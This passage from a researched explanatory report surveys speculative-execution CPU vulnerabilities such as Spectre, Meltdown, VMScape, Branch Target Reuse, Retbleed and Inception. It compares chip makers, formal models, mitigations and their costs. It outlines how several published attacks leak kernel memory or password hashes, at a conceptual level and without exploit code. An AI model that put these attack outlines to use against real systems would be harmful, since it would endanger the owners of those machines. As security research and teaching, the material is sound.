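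AMD was also the more exposed maker in a Spectre-type case that year. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) published the abstract of an ETH Zurich paper on VMScape, an attack that lets a customer's virtual machine influence the predictions of the host that runs it. The researchers found ways to do this on all AMD designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but on only one Intel design, Coffee Lake. On Zen 4 they read memory at 32 bytes per second from QEMU, the host program that imitates a computer's hardware for the virtual machine. Reading a gigabyte at that speed would take about a year, but QEMU may hold the keys that encrypt the customer's disk, and a 256-bit (32-byte) key would take one second to read once the attacker had found it.

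Other recent flaws affect Intel instead. *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, describes a weakness in the timing of predictor updates that affects all recent Intel processors. It would be hard to rank either company as safer on the evidence of 2025 alone.

Apple, which designs its own processors for phones and computers, has recently extended speculation beyond guessing branches. Its M3, M4 and A17 Pro chips include a load value predictor, which guesses the data a load will return. If a load keeps returning the same number, the chip lets later instructions use that number before memory has delivered it. In 2025, researchers showed with an attack called FLOP that a wrong guess makes the chip compute with stale data, and they used the attack against the Safari and Chrome browsers. A companion attack, SLAP, exploits a predictor that guesses which address a load will read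 next.

Both are Spectre-type by Canella and colleagues' rule, since they start from a wrong prediction, but FLOP would not work on a chip that does not predict values. Like its rivals, Apple had adopted speculative execution, and by extending the technique further it created a leak that its rivals' chips did not necessarily have.

Makers can also introduce different weaknesses into a part that they all have. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) examines predictors that record the recent history of branches. These predictors have limited space, so each design needs a way to handle too many branches competing for it. In tests on several processors, designs handled this competition differently, which led to distinct vulnerabilities.

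### RISC-V chips

RISC-V is an instruction set that any company may use without paying for a licence. Most commercial RISC-V processors have been small and simple, and commercial chips had a reputation for being too simple to be vulnerable. Researchers who looked for Spectre on RISC-V had mostly studied open designs from universities.

*Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, reports tests of all the commercially available RISC-V processors with out-of-order execution. These are the P550 from the American company SiFive and the Xuantie C910 and C920 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. A range of Spectre attacks worked on them. The researchers also read arbitrary kernel memory, which nobody had previously done with Spectre on a real RISC-V chip.

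The test of SiFive and T-Head chips comes closest to a clean comparison across makers. Both companies are much younger than Intel, AMD or IBM and build for a different instruction set, so neither x86 nor circuitry inherited from Intel can explain the leak. Their chips do share branch prediction, speculative execution and caches with the others. Both companies also released their designs after January 2018, when the details of Spectre became public, but the designs were still vulnerable.

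Software for these chips was less prepared than software for Intel's or Arm's. The researchers found that compilers, operating systems and applications largely lacked Spectre mitigations on RISC-V. The instruction set has no dedicated instruction to stop speculation, so they tested which ordinary instructions have that effect on the chips. For several years, there had been no known attacks on RISC-V because few people had tried to find them, and this had led developers to leave the chips unprotected.

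### Branch Target Reuse

Many programs produce machine code while they run. A web browser, for example, uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler to translate a site's JavaScript into machine code. The browser deletes code it no longer needs and may put new code in the same place. Processors then run the new code, as the instruction set requires, but they may keep old predictions about where jumps in that region lead.

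In September 2026, VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and colleagues at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Italy published an attack that exploits these leftovers. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) demonstrates it on the Linux kernel, which lets ordinary users install small filter programs and compiles them with a JIT compiler. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker installs a filter and runs it, so that the branch predictor records where the jump into the filter leads.
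2. The attacker removes the filter and installs another that occupies some of the same memory. The old entry point now falls somewhere in the middle of the new filter.
3. When the attacker triggers the jump again, the processor follows the old prediction and transiently starts in the middle of the new code.

The new filter is harmless if the processor runs it from the beginning. But the attacker has chosen its constants (fixed numbers in the program) so that their bytes form different instructions when the processor starts partway through an instruction. Those different instructions read kernel memory and leave a trace in the cache.

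VUSec used this to steal the root password hash, a scrambled form of the administrator's password, after starting a program that loads it into memory. The attack reads only 8 bytes per second, so the researchers followed the kernel's list of running programs to find the right one and searched only its memory. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the test system ran Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings. According to Хакер's *Новая разновидность проблемы Spectre v2 угрожает процессорам Intel, AMD и Arm* (2026), the attack took about three minutes on Intel's Raptor Cove design and five on Lion Cove.

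Press reports disagree about the attack's speed. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives expected rates of 5.7 KB per second on Raptor Cove and 5.4 KB per second on Lion Cove, roughly 700 times VUSec's figure of 8 bytes per second. At VUSec's rate, a three-minute attack reads about 1,400 bytes. At 5.7 KB per second, reading that much would take a quarter of a second, which does not fit an attack that lasts several minutes. TechRadar's figures may originally have been in bytes, since 5.7 bytes per second is close to VUSec's rate. VUSec's own figure is the safer one to use.

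Every processor the team tested was affected, including models from Intel, AMD and Arm, according to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*. This finding concerns the underlying behaviour, in which old predictions survive after the code has changed. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that the complete exploit targets Intel systems and may not work the same way on others. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

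VUSec's other experiments show that the behaviour does not always lead easily to a working attack, even on one maker's chips. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, old predictions survived on Intel processors, and the group estimated that an attack could leak tens of bytes per second, but it did not complete one. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, the engine's own activity erased the old predictions before the researchers could use them, though they thought better timing might overcome this. AMD and Arm chips also show the behaviour, but a full attack on them would take further work of unknown difficulty.

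### The results by maker

In the table below, "leaks" means that at least one of a maker's processors leaks, though other models may be safe. "Blocked" means that a known design feature stops the attack, while "no leak found" means only that an attempt failed. A dash means that no work named in this or earlier sections reports a test.

| Maker or design | Spectre-type attacks | Meltdown itself | Other leaks after a fault or from internal buffers |
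|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Leaks: Kocher and colleagues; Canella and colleagues | Leaks: Lipp and colleagues. Blocked from Whiskey Lake onwards: Canella and colleagues | Leaks: Canella and colleagues on Foreshadow; the Fallout, RIDL and ZombieLoad researchers |
| AMD | Leaks: Kocher and colleagues; Canella and colleagues | Blocked: Canella and colleagues | Leaks: Canella and colleagues on the bound instruction; AMD on the scheduler attacks |
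| Arm designs | Leaks: Kocher and colleagues; Canella and colleagues | Leaks on some designs: Hill and colleagues. No leak found on those tested by Lipp and colleagues | Leaks: Arm on system registers, as Canella and colleagues report |
| Apple | Leaks: the FLOP and SLAP researchers | Leaks on some designs: Hill and colleagues | – |
| IBM POWER | Leaks, by IBM's own account: Mcilroy and colleagues | Leaks on some designs: Hill and colleagues | – |
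| RISC-V, out-of-order | Leaks: *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* | – | – |
| Cores without speculative execution, such as the Cortex-A53 | Blocked: Raspberry Pi | Blocked: Raspberry Pi | – |

The Spectre column shows the same result for all six makers, across four instruction sets, except for cores that do not speculate. This is the pattern a shared design flaw would produce. The Meltdown column is mixed, as one would expect if the flaw depends on a further choice that only some teams made. The cores without speculation are an imperfect control, however, because, as Canella and colleagues note, even simple in-order processors may allow effects similar to Meltdown.

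The last column is the least reliable guide to how the makers compare, because it depends heavily on which processors researchers tested, and they tested Intel's most. Lipp and colleagues list nine Intel processors on which Meltdown worked, and Canella and colleagues' main Spectre tests covered three Intel processors but only one Arm board. Suppose that 30% of each maker's designs have a certain flaw, and that researchers test designs at random. Their chance of finding the flaw at a given maker is 30% if they test one design, about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if they test three, and about 96% if they test nine. The maker whose designs are tested most is therefore likely to look worse even if all the makers are equally vulnerable.

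Each published attack on Intel also helped researchers develop the next one by giving them a working program and a better understanding of the chip. The number of published flaws per maker is therefore a poor measure of security. A confirmed leak is stronger evidence than the lack of a reported one, and an explanation of why an attack fails, such as AMD's dummy value, is stronger evidence of safety than any number of failed attacks.

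### What mixing makers did for buyers

If a cloud company ran half its servers on AMD chips in January 2018, that half was safe from Meltdown but not from Spectre. Buying Arm servers as well would not have protected the company from Spectre.

The safer supplier also changed over time. A company that moved entirely to AMD after Meltdown would have avoided Foreshadow and Fallout, but it would have been more exposed to VMScape than a company with recent Intel servers. Nobody in 2018 could have known which maker would have the next flaw specific to its processors.

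Owners of AMD and Arm machines were not immune to Branch Target Reuse, but an attacker could not run the published Intel exploit on their computers without adapting it. That gives owners time to install updates, which helps most against attackers who cannot adapt the exploit and much less against a well-funded group that can.

Using processors from several makers can increase the risk of leaks even though it protects against breakdowns, because a company can keep running if only some of its machines survive a flaw, but a secret is safe only if every machine that holds it is safe. Suppose, as before, that each of two makers has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw of its own in a given year. If a company stores the same encryption key on both makers' servers, the chance that at least one copy is exposed is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, against 5% with a single maker. To benefit from the mix,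 the company has to keep different secrets on the two halves or be able to move a secret quickly to the half that is still safe.

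## What formal analysis proves about the cause

Tests show that chips from separate teams leak, but they cannot cover every chip and program, and they do not explain why chips that work correctly leak. Since 2018 researchers have also studied the problem mathematically, by defining a simplified processor and what an attacker can observe, then proving what follows.

### The instruction set as an incomplete contract

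The instruction set is the agreement between software developers and chip designers. It covers results but not timing, so a chip can satisfy it and still leak information. In January 2018, Kocher and colleagues traced the fault to this gap. They wrote that software security depends on a common understanding of "what information CPU implementations are (and are not) permitted to expose", and that instruction sets would have to include clear guidance on this. Hill and colleagues argued that Spectre had exposed a flaw in the industry's definition of correct hardware, unchanged since 1964. They called that definition Architecture 1.0 and challenged computer scientists to develop an Architecture 2.0, under which every correct chip would run existing software and prevent timing leaks like Spectre.

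The lfence instruction is a practical example of the gap. On x86 chips it makes later memory reads wait, and in 2018 it also seemed to stop speculation, so programmers could place it after a bounds check to block variant 1. But Intel's manual did not define its effect on speculation, so nobody could be sure it would work on every chip. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, Intel's engineers told Kocher and colleagues that the company would revise the definition to specify that lfence blocks speculative execution. Arm had a similar problem. Its existing chips did not speculate past a certain instruction that selects between two values, but the instruction set allowed future chips to do so. Arm added a new barrier instruction to guard against that.

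The gap explains how a leaking chip could count as correct, but not why the chip leaked. After a forbidden read, AMD's processors pass on a dummy value, while Intel's older ones passed on the real data. The x86 instruction set allowed both designs.

The processor can also lack information about the software. In Meltdown, the chip had a permission bit that marked the kernel's memory as forbidden. For variant 1, Hill and colleagues point out that the boundary may exist only in software, such as the one a browser draws around a website's JavaScript. The processor can't distinguish the check that enforces this boundary from any other comparison. Hill and colleagues expected future hardware to fix Meltdown and variant 2 fairly easily, but were less sure about variant 1.

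### Can software protect itself?

Mcilroy and colleagues, the Chrome engineers, studied whether software could keep secrets on such chips without help from the hardware. They first describe a computer very generally, as a rule that takes a program and the machine's current state and gives the next state. A real chip also has caches and predictors that the program can't see, so several internal states correspond to each visible one. The chip is correct if it can get from one visible state to the right next one, in any number of steps and ending in any matching internal state.

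A program can exploit this freedom by taking in a secret bit and finishing in the same visible state whether the bit was 0 or 1, but in an internal state that depends on the bit. It can then recover the bit by timing an operation whose speed depends on the internal state.

Making the clock less precise does not prevent this. In Mcilroy and colleagues' example, a read from the fastest cache takes 3 cycles and a read from the next one at least 12. At 3 GHz, the difference of 9 cycles is 3 nanoseconds, while the clocks that programming languages offer typically tick every 1,000 nanoseconds. The attacker can repeat the operation until the differences add up to a tick. The paper's amplification lemma gives the number of repetitions needed:

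repetitions = max(B, B/r) / δ, rounded up

Here δ is the time difference in steps, r is the number of clock ticks per step, and B is the largest error in a clock reading. If a step is one cycle, then δ = 9 and r = 1/3,000. A reading is never off by more than one tick, so B = 1 and B/r = 3,000. The attacker needs 3,000 / 9 repetitions, which rounds up to 334.

The lemma applies to any optimisation that a program can trigger repeatedly. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that nearly all optimisations qualify, because one that stopped after a fixed number of uses would barely speed up a long program. They also argue that a chip cannot adjust its clock to hide the time it saves, because the clock has to stay roughly accurate and the chip would therefore have to waste the time it had saved.

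These are general arguments, which the paper does not prove as theorems. They also apply to an ordinary cache on a processor that never speculates. They support the conclusion that a secret can leak if it affects the chip's internal state. Speculation makes this much worse because it lets secrets that the program would never have touched affect that state.

The paper models speculation by adding a branch predictor and a reorder buffer to a hypothetical processor with seven instructions. It proves that the speculating processor matches the ordinary one until the first wrong prediction. After that, the two can differ, because the reorder buffer tracks the values an instruction needs but not the branch that should determine whether it runs. A security check written as a branch therefore cannot stop the instructions after it from running speculatively.

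Mcilroy and colleagues used this model to design a software defence against variant 1, and sketched a proof that it works. The compiler reserves one register, which starts at 1. After each branch, instructions recompute the condition by arithmetic and set the register to 0 if the processor has taken the wrong path. The program multiplies every address by this register before reading, so all reads on a wrong path go to address 0. As long as nothing secret is stored there, the speculating processor reads only locations that an ordinary run would read.

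The defence does not work against the other variants. In variant 2, the attacker can send the processor into the middle of existing code, skipping the instructions that update the register. For variant 4, which exploits the predictor that guesses whether a read depends on an earlier write, Mcilroy and colleagues found no effective software defence. They thought protecting just one part of their compiler might take years, with no guarantee that the result would be complete.

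"Spectre is here to stay" concludes that in most programming languages with a clock, on most processors of the time, an attacker can write a function that reads any bit of memory in its own address space, despite the language's safety rules. The paper calls this function the universal read gadget.

Both experiments and the model support this broader conclusion. The team built working attacks in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for code on websites. Variant 1 leaked more than 1 KB per second in C++ with 99.99% accuracy, and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock. Variant 4 was far less reliable, with a success rate that started at 0.01% and reached at most 20% with various techniques.

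The conclusion assumes that the attacker can run code and read some kind of clock, and that the secret is in the same address space. Because of the last condition, Chrome's developers moved different websites into separate processes, so that the hardware's memory protection separates them. The argument also assumes that the processor discards its wrong guesses but keeps traces of them. If a chip left no traces, a wrong guess would not expose memory in this way, although ordinary cache attacks would still be possible.

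### Speculative non-interference

To check whether a particular program is safe, researchers needed an exact definition of a speculative leak. *SPECTECTOR* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called speculative non-interference. It assumes an observer who sees the address of every memory access and the destination of every jump, but not the data itself.

Take two runs of a program that start with the same public data but different secrets. If the observer cannot tell them apart on a processor without speculation, the observer must not be able to tell them apart on a processor with speculation either. Let N(s) be what the observer sees without speculation when the program starts in state s, and S(s) what the observer sees with it. The program is safe in this sense if, for all states s and t with the same public data:

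if N(s) = N(t), then S(s) = S(t)

The bounds-check fragment from variant 1 fails this test. Suppose again that array1 has 16 entries and x is 5,000, and that the secret byte is 75 in one run and 76 in the other.

| | Secret byte is 75 | Secret byte is 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen without speculation | Read of array1_size, then a jump past the second line | The same |
| Seen with speculation | Also reads of position 5,000 of array1 and position 19,200 of array2 | Also reads of position 5,000 of array1 and position 19,456 of array2 |

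Without speculation, the runs look identical because the check fails and the program never accesses the secret, but when the processor speculates, the last read reveals the secret.

The definition compares the two kinds of processor, so it isolates the leak that speculation adds. A program that uses a password to choose a table entry in normal operation would leak even on the simplest chip, so the definition does not attribute that leak to speculation. A program can therefore pass the test and still be insecure for other reasons.

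The result also does not depend on how a maker built its branch predictor. Guarnieri and colleagues prove that if a program is safe with an imaginary predictor that gets every branch wrong, it is safe with any predictor, provided the processor runs no more than a set number of instructions after a wrong guess. This fits the laboratory results, in which all four ways of training the variant 1 predictor worked on Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

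The original tests used a limit of 200 instructions, based on typical reorder buffer sizes. The buffer in Intel's Skylake can hold 224, so the check might miss a leak that needed 210. Users of the method can raise the limit.

Their tool, also called Spectector, applies the definition automatically. The team tested it on 240 small programs, made by compiling 15 vulnerable fragments by Kocher in different ways. It detected every leak Kocher had identified and some subtle new ones, and it found that compilers sometimes added unnecessary protection. The team also used it to prove that a protection in the Clang compiler works for the standard bounds-check fragment. Clang adds instructions that force the second address to the same value whenever the index is out of range, so the observer sees the same reads whatever the secret is.

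### Contracts between hardware and software

Whether a program is safe also depends on the chip that runs it. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to specify what information a chip may leak when it runs a program, which the usual agreement between hardware and software leaves out.

A contract specifies what an attacker may learn from each step of a program. A processor satisfies it if any two runs that look the same under the contract also look the same to an attacker who observes the hardware. Programmers must keep secrets from affecting anything the contract exposes. The researchers prove that if the processor satisfies the contract and the program meets this requirement, the hardware does not reveal the secrets to that attacker. They then use a model processor to work out which designs satisfy which contracts.

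| What the attacker may learn | From which instructions | Which modelled processors satisfy the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Memory addresses and jumps | Those on the program's real path | A simple in-order processor without speculation |
| Memory addresses, jumps and all loaded data | Those on the program's real path | Speculative processors with certain proposed defences |
| Memory addresses and jumps | Those on the real path and on wrongly predicted paths | Speculative processors with or without those defences |

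Ordinary speculative processors satisfy the contract in the last row. If Intel and AMD had published such a contract in the 1990s, an unprotected bounds check would have been a programming error, although the same secrets would have leaked. Who is at fault for variant 1 therefore depends partly on how the contract divides the work between hardware and software, and mathematics cannot settle that.

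Researchers can also test real chips against a contract without knowing how the chips work inside. A violation consists of a program and two inputs that an attacker should be unable to tell apart under the contract but can tell apart on the chip. *Revizor* (2021) describes a tool that searched for violations on Intel processors. It found Spectre, the buffer leaks related to RIDL and ZombieLoad, and load value injection, in which an attacker plants data for a victim's transient instructions to use. It also found new variants and raised no false alarms. A search that finds no violations, like a failed attack, does little to prove that a chip satisfies the contract.

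### What proofs leave open about real chips

The model processor in the contracts paper speculates only on branches, whereas real chips also predict whether a read depends on an earlier write, and Apple's recent ones predict the data a read will return. The model's cache records which memory blocks it holds but not their contents, so the model cannot represent a leak like RIDL, where a load picks up another program's leftover data. The modelled attacker observes caches, predictors and part of the reorder buffer, but not power consumption. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026), a later account of the Spectector method, accordingly guarantees only that a program that passes its check is secure "against the modeled speculative behaviors".

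Mcilroy and colleagues' proof for variant 1 has the same kind of limit. Their defence uses arithmetic on the array's length to decide whether to block a read. A chip that guesses data could start that arithmetic with a wrong length and let the read through. The proof also doesn't cover later changes to the software. On a correct path the extra arithmetic has no effect, so an optimiser may treat it as useless. This happened in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where an engineer unwittingly added an optimisation that removed some of the protections.

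Details missing from a processor model weaken a proof of safety much more than a proof that a program leaks. The bounds-check leak needs only branch prediction, instructions that run ahead of the check, and a cache, and experiments have confirmed it on many real chips. Most further optimisations would leave it in place. But a proof of safety can fail if a designer adds one feature that the model lacks. Outsiders cannot easily check a model against the chip, because makers keep their designs secret.

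### Is speculation inherently unsafe?

The proofs support the claim that speculation is unsafe when discarded instructions leave traces that depend on secrets, rather than the stronger claim that it is inherently unsafe. If it were inherently unsafe, the only full remedy would be to give it up.

One design in the contracts paper is speculative taint tracking. The processor may load data and compute with it before a guess is confirmed, but it holds back any operation that would reveal that data. In the bounds-check fragment, it could fetch the secret byte early but would not use it as a position in array2 until it knew whether x was in range. When the check showed that x was out of range, it would discard the work. Another design delays the speculative loads themselves. Guarnieri and colleagues prove that neither design leaks data loaded only on a wrong path, though both still speculate and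 run instructions out of order.

This is consistent with the argument that attackers can observe nearly any optimisation. An attacker can still time a program on such a chip and learn, for example, that the processor guessed a branch correctly. But the outcomes of a program's own branches are visible under every contract in the table, so programmers already have to keep secrets out of them.

Hiding the traces is harder than delaying the operations that create them. Kocher and colleagues explained in 2018 why it is not enough for a chip to keep speculative reads in a separate buffer and copy them to the cache only after the guess proves right. A read that depends on a secret is faster if the data is already in the cache, so the next speculative operation starts sooner. Another program that shares part of the chip may be able to detect the difference in timing.

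The delaying designs also leave a gap for encryption software, which has to load its key in normal operation. If the processor then guesses wrong, it may run code that uses the key as an address. Taint tracking does not delay this read, because the key was not loaded speculatively. Programmers of encryption software usually write constant-time code, in which secrets never affect an address or a jump, but that rule traditionally covers only the path the program actually takes. Guarnieri and colleagues prove that the defences they studied are enough for a browser that confines a website's code with ordinary bounds checks, but not for constant-time code. *ProSpeCT* (2023) proposes a secure form of speculation for constant-time code.

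More protective designs generally run more slowly. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, try to limit the slowdown by having the programmer mark the values that need protection. Their new instruction, dfence x, keeps the value in register x from reaching later instructions until it is no longer speculative. Unlike lfence, it lets unrelated instructions continue. In the bounds-check fragment, the programmer would put it between the two array reads.

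The instruction also works against variant 4. Software cannot detect that a read has returned overwritten data, but the hardware tracks whether its guess has been confirmed, so it can hold the value back.

Davoli and colleagues also wrote a checker for Jasmin, a programming language for fast encryption code. The checker treats everything loaded from memory as possibly secret during speculation until a dfence has cleared it, and rejects programs that use an uncleared value as an address or a branch condition. They prove that programs that pass do not leak through the variants the proof covers.

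The researchers built the dfence instruction into Proteus, a prototype RISC-V processor, and measured an average slowdown of less than 1% on encryption programs. In the same benchmarks, a hardware setting that turns off the predictor behind variant 4 slowed programs by up to 56%, and a software defence against variant 1 slowed them by up to 9%. The result may not carry over to other software, because encryption code is short and its programmers know which data is secret. The researchers say dfence could also protect ordinary programs, but they have not evaluated that.

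The design relies on other defences to stop variant 2 and attacks on the return predictor. It does not cover leaks through power consumption or changes in clock speed. It also needs a change to the instruction set, so it cannot protect computers already in use.

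## How the fixes performed in deployed systems

Computers already in use in January 2018 had to rely on updates to operating systems, browsers, compilers and microcode, the internal instructions that a maker can replace after selling a processor. Most of these mitigations block one way of exploiting a leak but leave speculation in place.

### What each fix blocks

Kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) is the Linux name for KAISER, a patch that the Graz group wrote to hide the kernel's location. A processor uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical memory addresses. With KPTI, the kernel keeps two sets of these tables. While a program runs, the processor uses a set that omits nearly all of the kernel. It switches to the full set when the program makes a system call, a request to the kernel to do something such as read a file. A Meltdown attacker can therefore read almost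 none of the kernel's memory. Microsoft and Apple shipped similar changes for Windows and macOS.

KPTI does not stop Spectre, because in a Spectre attack the victim's own code reads the secret. Against variant 1, Linux developers add lfence or protective arithmetic one bounds check at a time, so they have to find every check that an outsider can influence. Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Janus* that putting full barriers everywhere slows programs too much, while tools that search for known dangerous patterns miss some cases. Their defence reuses an Arm feature that verifies a cryptographic signature on an address. It slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 3.85% on average, but it is a research prototype.

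In mid-2018, Chrome enabled site isolation, which puts different websites in separate processes, for nearly all of its desktop users. Google estimated that this increased memory use by 10–13%. A malicious page may still read the memory of its own process, but that memory should no longer contain other sites' passwords.

Variant 2 needed a defence for indirect jumps. Intel's *Retpoline* explains that these are common because C and C++ programmers often call functions through stored addresses. Retpoline, devised at Google, replaces each of these jumps with a return instruction. The code first makes a call, which puts the address of a harmless endless loop into the return predictor, and then swaps the real return address for the intended destination. The processor speculatively runs the loop until it has read the real destination, and it never uses the prediction the attacker planted. It also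 loses the benefit of predicting the jump. AMD recommended a lighter version for its own chips, with an lfence before each jump.

The makers also added controls to the hardware. Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) prevents less privileged code from steering the kernel's jumps, but on older chips the kernel has to switch it on at every entry. Intel's enhanced version, eIBRS, needs switching on only once, at startup. eIBRS and Arm's equivalent, CSV2, keep the branch target buffer's entries for programs separate from the kernel's. The Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier (IBPB) is meant to stop earlier jumps from influencing later ones, and operating systems use it mainly when switching between users or virtual machines.

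In 2022, Barberis, Frigo and colleagues checked in *Branch History Injection* which of these fixes Linux used. Linux relied on retpoline for an Intel Coffee Lake chip, on eIBRS for Intel chips from Cascade Lake onwards, and on AMD's lighter retpoline for the AMD chips they examined. Retpoline does not work on Arm, so Linux cleared the predictor on older Arm chips and relied on CSV2 on newer ones.

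### The faulty patches of 2018

Companies had prepared the first updates in secret, with little outside testing, and several went wrong.

Intel's new microcode made some computers with Broadwell and Haswell processors restart unexpectedly. On 22 January 2018, Intel told computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing it. Microsoft then released a Windows update solely to switch off the variant 2 protection that depended on this microcode.

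Some computers with older AMD processors would not start after Microsoft's January update, which included a Meltdown fix those processors did not need. Microsoft stopped sending the update to the affected machines and said that some AMD chipsets did not match the documentation it had received.

The most dangerous mistake was in the Meltdown fix for 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2. Microsoft set one permission wrongly, which let any program read and change the page tables. In March, the researcher Ulf Frisk showed that a program could reach all of physical memory at gigabytes per second, using ordinary reads and writes. That was thousands of times faster than Meltdown, which could only read. Microsoft issued an emergency correction at the end of March, so machines that had installed the January update promptly were exposed for almost three months.

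### Slowdowns in 2018 and since

In early 2018, T-Systems, a German company that rents out cloud servers, measured how long a system call took on Linux with and without the fixes. KPTI made the call 2.6 times as long on an older kernel, adding 140 nanoseconds, and 3.3 times as long on newer ones, adding 150 nanoseconds. IBRS made it between 7.5 and 14 times as long, adding more than 600 nanoseconds.

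The effect on a whole program depends on how often it calls the kernel. A program that makes 100,000 system calls per second would lose 1.5% of its time to KPTI and 6% to IBRS. At a million calls per second, it would lose 15% and 60%. A program that does long calculations without calling the kernel would lose almost nothing. Microsoft's guidance at the time fits this pattern. The company expected single-digit percentage slowdowns on Windows 10 machines with Intel chips from 2016 or later, larger ones on older chips, and the most significant ones on servers that read and write a lot of data.

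Newer hardware removed some of these slowdowns. Chips that block Meltdown in hardware do not need KPTI, and eIBRS avoids the repeated switching. But whenever researchers defeated a faster defence, some owners had to go back to a slower one.

In 2022, AMD's lighter retpoline proved insufficient, and AMD switched to the full version. 3DTested's *AMD CPUs See Less Than 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations* reports Phoronix's tests of the change on Linux 5.17. A desktop Ryzen 9 5900X lost about 9% of its performance in its two worst tests, while a server chip, the EPYC 72F3, lost 8.9% in networking and 7.2% in storage. Some workloads ran 2.2–3.8% faster.

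Estimates of the slowdown from fixing Retbleed, an attack published that July, vary more. SecurityWeek reports up to 28%, while ETH Zurich's announcement of the attack gave 14% for AMD's patches and 39% for Intel's. Phoronix's *Benchmarking The Linux Mitigated Performance For Retbleed* found measurable slowdowns in databases and web servers on the affected chips, but newer processors did not need the patches.

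In 2023, researchers tested the most drastic remedy, clearing the whole branch predictor at every entry to the kernel. It added between 93.1% and 239.2% to running time on AMD's Zen 1 and Zen 2 designs. Linux uses a defence with less overhead by default. The microcode that Intel released in 2025 against Branch Privilege Injection had an overhead of at most 2.7% on its Alder Lake chips, according to the researchers who found that flaw.

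The system-call times from 2018 are not comparable with the later percentages because they measure different things. The later tests also focus on newly patched chips and on programs that call the kernel often, so they overstate the slowdown for a typical laptop owner.

### How researchers broke the defences

Barberis and colleagues published Branch History Injection in March 2022. Intel's eIBRS and Arm's CSV2 isolate the branch predictor's table of jump destinations, and chipmakers had assumed that this would stop programs from influencing the kernel's predicted jumps. But the predictor also uses the history of recent branches to choose an entry from the table, and that history was not isolated. An attacker's program could arrange its own branches so that the predictor chose the wrong entry for the kernel's next jump, one that the kernel itself had created.

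The exploit used eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel. Barberis and colleagues recommended closing eBPF to ordinary users and going back to retpoline, which they considered the only practical defence for the foreseeable future. In 2024, researchers showed that the attack also worked without eBPF. Intel then advised clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel, or using a hardware control on newer chips.

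Four months after that recommendation, *RETBLEED* (Wikner and Razavi, 2022) broke retpoline, which depends on returns being safer than jumps. When the return predictor on some Intel chips runs out of entries, they fall back on the predictor for indirect jumps, which an attacker can train. Older AMD chips could treat a return as an ordinary jump even without running out of entries. AMD replaced every return in the kernel with a jump to one shared return, and Linux cleaned the prediction for that return at each kernel entry. Intel's fix was to switch on IBRS for the vulnerable chips. Windows already used IBRS on them, so it needed no new fix.

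AMD's fix lasted about a year. In *INCEPTION*, Trujillo, Wikner and Razavi (2023) questioned the assumption that an attacker has to plant false predictions before the kernel starts running. AMD's chips predict whether an instruction is a jump before they decode it, so a suitable false prediction can make them treat an ordinary addition as a jump or a function call. Each imaginary call adds an entry to the return predictor. The attack triggers a chain of these calls while the kernel is running, filling the predictor with an address of the attacker's choice. On a Zen 4 machine, the attack found and read the password hash file in 40 minutes, in 6 of 10 attempts.

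Linux defends against Inception with Safe RET, which sends every kernel return through a short routine. The routine makes a call to put a harmless address on top of the return predictor, removes the matching entry from the program's real list of return addresses, and then returns. The processor may speculate at the harmless address, but then continues at the correct one.

In all these attacks, the attacker's program influences the kernel from outside. In May 2025, *Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida) showed that even perfect separation between programs and the kernel would not be enough, because an attacker can get the kernel to mistrain its own predictor. One method, like the later Branch Target Reuse, uses the kernel's filter programs, whose branches run inside the kernel and build up the history the attacker wants. The paper also showed that on some Intel chips a direct jump, whose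 destination is fixed, could train the prediction for an indirect one. IBPB did not clear these predictions, so one user could again attack another.

Branch Privilege Injection, also from May 2025, exploits an assumption about timing. Intel's chips update the predictor slightly after a jump has run. If the program enters the kernel in the meantime, the chip can record the program's prediction as though the kernel had made it, and eIBRS then lets the kernel use it.

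VMScape, published that September, exploited a gap in the defences, which separated customers' virtual machines from the host's kernel but not fully from QEMU, an ordinary program that runs outside the kernel. AMD said it would help Linux and hypervisor developers prepare mitigations, according to a notice relayed by the server maker MiTAC Computing.

| Attack | Defence it defeated | Makers affected | Leak rate in a demonstration |
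|---|---|---|---|
| Branch History Injection, 2022 | eIBRS, CSV2 | Intel, Arm | Barberis and colleagues: 160 bytes per second on Intel |
| Retbleed, 2022 | Retpoline | Intel, AMD | Wikner and Razavi: 219 bytes per second on Intel Coffee Lake, 3.9 KB on AMD Zen 2 |
| Inception, 2023 | Cleaning or isolating the predictor on kernel entry | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Trujillo and colleagues: 39 bytes per second on Zen 4 |
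| Training Solo, 2025 | Isolation between programs and kernel | Intel, and Arm for some variants | Wiebing and Giuffrida: 1.7 KB per second on Intel Lunar Lake, 17 KB on 10th- and 11th-generation chips |
| Branch Privilege Injection, 2025 | eIBRS | Intel | Rüegge and colleagues: more than 5 KB per second |
| VMScape, 2025 | Isolation between virtual machines and host | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 5; Intel Coffee Lake | ETH Zurich: 32 bytes per second on Zen 4 |

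At 17 KB per second, reading a gigabyte would take about 16 hours, and at 39 bytes per second about 297 days.

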